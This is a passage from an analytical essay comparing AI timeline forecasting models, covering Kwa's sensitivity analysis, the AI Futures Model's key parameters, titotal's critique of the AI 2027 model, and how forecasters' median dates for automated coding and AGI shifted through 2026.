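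To find out which parameters matter, Kwa fixes one at a time, samples the rest and records the median year. A gentler slope (a higher 1/v) and a higher β (the exponent for how quickly improvements get harder to find) delay the date most. The median reaches 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6, and a β of 0.9 gives 2034. By his figures, a 1/v above 3.6 is enough on its own, so his conclusion that a date after 2036 would take both a gentle slope and a high β is slightly too strong. If his triangular distribution for 1/v is symmetrical, about 10% of the draws are that high. With David Rein's preferred lower bound of 2.1, the proportion is 16%, and the date in the middle case moves about a year later.

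β has a large effect because the growth rate of software efficiency tends towards the growth rate of research output divided by β. This is the same balance that Whitfill and colleagues used in their forecast of a compute slowdown. Suppose research output keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, as it did in the first year of the worked example. Software efficiency then settles at a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year if β is 1, about 4-fold if β is 0.65 and about 21-fold if β is 0.3.

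Kwa finds that the labour share, α/(α + ζ), has little effect, even though automation speeds up research only by adding labour. Labour and compute both grow quickly, so moving weight from one to the other barely changes research output. In the middle case, by the time AI can do 99% of the research, parallel labour has grown about 740-fold and compute about 280-fold. Research output has risen about 180-fold at the lowest labour share in Kwa's range and 220-fold at the highest.

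Kwa uses the same compute schedule and the same initial growth in software efficiency, fivefold a year, in every run, so his sensitivity analysis does not test either assumption. Yet he names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties behind AI timelines. Epoch AI's newsletter essay gives an interval of 2× to 50× a year. For the middle slope, the hand calculation gives 8.8 years at 2× and 3.0 years at 50×, compared with 5.7 years at Kwa's 5×.

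A forecaster who estimates the slope from the recent growth of uplift avoids most of this problem. If AI keeps gaining 0.88 logits a year, Kwa's estimate from two dates, it will reach 99% automation in 5.8 years, however fast effective compute is growing. Faster compute growth would only mean that the curve is flatter than the forecaster thought.

### Two tests by a reader

One reader of Kwa's note changed the research equation so that labour and compute could replace each other less easily. In the extreme case, the scarcer input sets the pace of research. The reader had expected the change to be crucial, as economists generally think it is, but it delayed the forecast by perhaps two years.

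The small effect makes sense if labour and compute grow by similar amounts, because neither then falls far behind. But Kwa finds that in runs where automation reaches 99% around 2030, each human or AI coder has much less compute than today. In runs that reach 99% in 2035, each has about as much as today. Making labour and compute harder to substitute for each other should therefore delay the earliest dates most and leave the later ones nearly unchanged.

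The reader's other test set β to a trillion, which stops software efficiency from rising, so only compute moves AI along the automation curve. The model still gave 99% automation by 2045. A check with 1/v at 2.85 gives about 98% by 2045 and 99% around 2050, which is close enough to support the reader's point.

Kwa assumes that compute grows roughly 250,000-fold by 2045. With that growth, the model forecasts almost complete automation within about 25 years even if software never improves again. Half the model's equations describe how research produces better software, but removing their effect delays the date by only about 13 years. The logistic curve and the assumed compute growth are enough to produce the rest of the forecast. One reader did not know how to judge whether the curve was plausible. Kwa agreed that its shape was very important and asked for ideas on how to measure it.

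This is also the best reason to take Lifland's main objection seriously. He thought the model was "implausibly confident" that 99% automation would arrive before 2040, and asked how its results related to Kwa's overall views. Kwa replied that he was more uncertain than the model. He had not worked out probabilities for his overall views, and might need to build other simple models for cases where progress takes longer.

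The spread of simulated dates comes only from Kwa's parameter ranges. No run has compute growth ending in 2030, or a group of tasks that stays out of reach for decades. Kwa acknowledges such outcomes in the text. He expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall" or someone deliberately slows it. By a wall he means that growth in compute and labour slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and companies run out of useful new ways to spend resources. The chance of a date after 2040 depends heavily on how likely such a wall is, but the simulation assigns it no probability.

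### What moves the date in the AI Futures Model

The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model can produce a late date in more ways. After talking to its authors, Kwa listed the doubling difficulty factor g, the current doubling time and the horizon requirement as the settings that most affect when an Automated Coder arrives. One of the authors then changed these settings on the project's website and posted the results in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. In the table, superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

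| Change to the website's starting settings | Automated Coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| g raised to 0.99 | January 2040 | March 2044 |
| Present doubling time raised to 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 |
| Horizon requirement at its maximum, g at 0.95 | July 2038 | August 2042 |
| The same, with a doubling time of 6 months | August 2040 | November 2044 |

The median date in the model's random runs with Lifland's parameters was late 2030. Changing either g or the doubling time alone could delay the Automated Coder by about nine years. Raising the horizon requirement to its maximum could not cause that long a delay by itself, because when g is well below 1, the last doublings take very little extra progress.

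The author ran these tests to explain why changing g also lengthened the period between the Automated Coder and superintelligence. That period was about four years whichever setting caused the delay. Compute is growing more slowly by 2040, so everything after the Automated Coder also takes longer. The author added that a more distant endpoint flattens the automation curve, which could also contribute.

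Setting g to exactly 1, so that every doubling takes the same amount of progress, has produced several different dates:

- Kokotajlo, keeping his other parameters, got 2034, five years later than his usual result. In a separate discussion he gave 2035.
- With g at 1 and a present doubling time of about 4 months, his date was 2030.
- A reader who changed only this setting on the website got 2042.
- Kwa reports that g can move the date from 2028 to 2049, and he has attributed the 2049 figure to a g of 1.

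Differences in the horizon requirement probably explain much of this. Kokotajlo required a horizon of three years at the time, and Lifland required about 125 years. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the website originally opened with Lifland's parameters, so the reader's 2042 result probably used his requirement. That date fits well with the January 2040 result at a g of 0.99.

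Lifland's required time horizon is 5.4 doublings longer than Kokotajlo's. In December both assumed 5.5 months per doubling, so the extra doublings should add two and a half years, but their results are seven or eight years apart. Their other parameters also differ, but part of the gap must arise because the extra doublings come in the 2030s, when compute and staff grow more slowly in the model. Kokotajlo's 2030 result shows the reverse effect, since a shorter doubling time gets AI to the required horizon before most of the slowdown.

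Kwa's 2049 is harder to compare with the other dates because he does not give his other settings. He may also have used a different statistic. The AI Futures Project warns that the median date over many random runs sometimes differs significantly from the date in a single run with every parameter set to its median. Newspapers added to the confusion in early 2026 by comparing single-run dates from the new model with 2027, which had been the forecasters' most likely single year for some milestones but never their median for superintelligence.

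Whichever statistic is used, the forecast date depends on g, and the evidence for any particular value of g is weak. With one person's parameters, changing g from his preferred value to 1 moves the forecast five years later. Kokotajlo's 2030 run shows that a forecaster can reject superexponential growth and still get an early date if the fast doublings since 2024 continue.

### Early speed-ups and the AI 2027 model

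The AI Futures Project's previous model, published with *AI 2027* in April 2025, can be used to test how much the shape of the uplift curve matters. It forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. With median parameters, the version that extended the time horizon gave January 2027 if growth was superexponential and September 2028 if it was exponential. The AI Futures Model, also with Lifland's median parameters, gives December 2031 for the same milestone. The authors break down the five-year difference from the superexponential case as follows.

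| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter values, mostly for the growth of the time horizon | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and human labour | 1 year |
| Experiment compute included as an input to research | 1 year |

Only the first row contains much new evidence. The authors attribute 0.6 years of the total to 80% horizons growing more slowly than they expected. They say improvements to the model changed their views more than new data did.

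The two-year delay has two causes. First, the old model left out diminishing returns, so if AI doubled the speed of software research and kept it doubled, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. Second, it gave AI too much influence too early. It assumed that halfway to the superhuman coder, measured in the logarithm of effective compute, AI would be halfway to its final uplift on a logarithmic scale. With a logistic curve and Amdahl's law, the gain (uplift minus 1) grows exponentially instead, so more of the increase comes near the end. The table compares the two methods for an uplift that rises from 1.1 to 10.

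| Distance covered | Uplift, AI 2027 method | Uplift, logistic with Amdahl's law |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 75% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 |

Suppose people without AI would need ten years to cover the whole distance. If each year's progress is multiplied by the uplift at that time, they finish in 3.7 years with the old method and 5.1 years with the logistic curve. The two curves start and end at the same values, and uplifts of 1.9 and 1.3 would be hard to tell apart with today's surveys.

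In the comparison, the curve's shape had less effect than other changes. The AI Futures Project does not say how much of the two years came from diminishing returns. It attributes half of the reduction in early uplift to a bug in the old interpolation and the other half to the method itself, so the choice of curve can account for at most about a year. An uncertainty of that size remains whenever a modeler fixes today's uplift and the final uplift and has to guess the values in between.

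### titotal's critique

The earlier model's speed-up equation had already failed a simple check against the past. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025, the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined the model's code and extended the equation back to 2022. The equation put progress in 2025 at about 1.1 times its speed without AI help. For 2022 it gave a multiplier well below 1, which implied that progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Nikola Jurkovic, one of the forecasters, had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

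The equation made the whole uplift grow exponentially, so it gave a value below 1 for 2022, which would mean that AI was slowing research down. If only the gain above 1 grows exponentially, as on a logistic curve with Amdahl's law, uplift approaches 1 going back in time but never falls below it. The newer model is therefore better on this point, for a reason unrelated to its later dates.

titotal's main target was the superexponential curve for the time horizon. In the original model the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time, so the horizon became infinite after 45 months. That date does not depend on the starting horizon or on the requirement. Another reader cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median date of 2035, with the most likely date in mid-2026. The forecasters had also fixed the 10% figure, allowing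 no uncertainty about one of the most influential numbers in the model.

The data gave little basis for choosing a curve. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to the 11 points then on METR's chart, and they fit almost equally well. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. With arguments for ignoring certain points, titotal could give six interpretations of the same data, in which a superhuman coder arrived within a year, in ten years or never.

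Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that several of the criticisms were right and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They agreed that a graph they had publicised did not represent their model, and dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth. A revised model that Lifland had posted shortly before the critique already treated the 10% as uncertain. Its two versions had medians of 2029 and 2030 but still gave about a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo first wrote that the criticisms would not move their overall median much, but later edited this to say that a significant change was plausible.

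Lifland and Kokotajlo's remaining disagreement with titotal was about method. They think a model should include every factor that seems important, guessing values where there is no data, because leaving a factor out is also a guess. titotal thinks each added parameter needs evidence or a strong theoretical argument, since otherwise the model can produce whatever answer its authors already favour. The parameter g supports titotal's view, because its value was a guess in both models, yet it moves the forecast date by years. But the plain exponential that titotal considered the safer reading of METR's data was also an assumption, and it soon turned out to be too slow.

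Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a measured 80% horizon of about 72 to 96 minutes, depending on how METR fitted the success curve. For that month, the superexponential curve, before any speed-up from AI research, predicts about 78 minutes. An exponential with the same starting point and a constant 4.5-month doubling time predicts 70 minutes, and METR's original seven-month trend predicts 40. The measurement counts against the seven-month trend. It cannot distinguish the other two curves, whose predictions are only eight minutes apart, even though the superexponential reaches an infinite horizon in early 2029 and the exponential never does.

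### How the medians moved

The AI Futures Project has published the history of both forecasters' medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This milestone comes after the Automated Coder. The dates are overall judgements, which include adjustments to the model's output. The April 2026 dates include the shift of about 1.5 years that the project announced that month.

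| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to the model, and evidence that AI had slowed developers down. Kokotajlo: a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Lifland: early results from the AI Futures Model. Kokotajlo: progress slower than in *AI 2027* |
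| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished AI Futures Model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons, and signs that AI coding had become more useful |

Over nine months, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half. Over the next three months, both moved about a year and a half earlier. Lifland's delay came mostly from changes to the model, as the breakdown of the five years suggests. The 2026 reversal came much more from events, although the forecasters also changed some assumptions.

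In December 2025, the model's median date for the Automated Coder was 2029 with Kokotajlo's parameters and late 2030 with Lifland's. Kokotajlo added a year, mainly out of caution. Lifland moved his date to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. His 80% interval ran from mid-2027 to 2085, far wider than the gap between the two men's forecasts.

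In April, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. (The starting points are a few months earlier than the dates announced in December.) It gave four reasons, which are not all the same kind of evidence:

- The forecasters added results for new AI models, including Opus 4.6. This was new data.
- They switched to METR's revised task suite, a change in measurement that made growth look faster.
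- They shortened the present doubling time, because of both changes above and a further look at existing results.
- Kokotajlo cut his horizon requirement, which was a judgement prompted by experience with Opus 4.6.

The project did not publish how much each reason contributed, but the formula for horizon growth gives a rough estimate. If g is 0.9, today's 80% horizon is 3.1 hours and effective compute grows steadily, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings a three-year horizon forward by about ten months, from about 38 months away to about 27. Lowering the requirement to one year then saves only two more months. Lifland's median also moved by more than a year without a cut in the requirement. The faster doubling time was therefore probably the main cause of both forecasters' revisions, and if it reflects a temporary boost from reinforcement learning, much of the revision will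 have to be reversed.

The forecasters also compare events with the *AI 2027* scenario. This method avoids the time horizon's uncertain endpoint but assumes the scenario has the order of events right. In April they judged that an Automated Coder would arrive in 2028 if events continued at roughly 65% of the scenario's speed. In August they put the speed at 70% to 90%, and at 75% the date became mid-2027, so a difference of ten percentage points in a loosely defined average moved the date by up to a year.

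The August update, which made coding uplift the main anchor, moved the medians only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo's simple calculation from uplift gives 21 months from August 2026, or May 2028, which is almost the same as his April median. Brendan Halstead published his own forecast for the first time. With his parameters, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

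In the same update, the forecasters said that from then on they would assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a deliberate slowdown by governments. They admitted that they had not been clear about this before and that some of them had already been making the assumption. The August medians are therefore not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, and part of any small shift may come from the changed definition.
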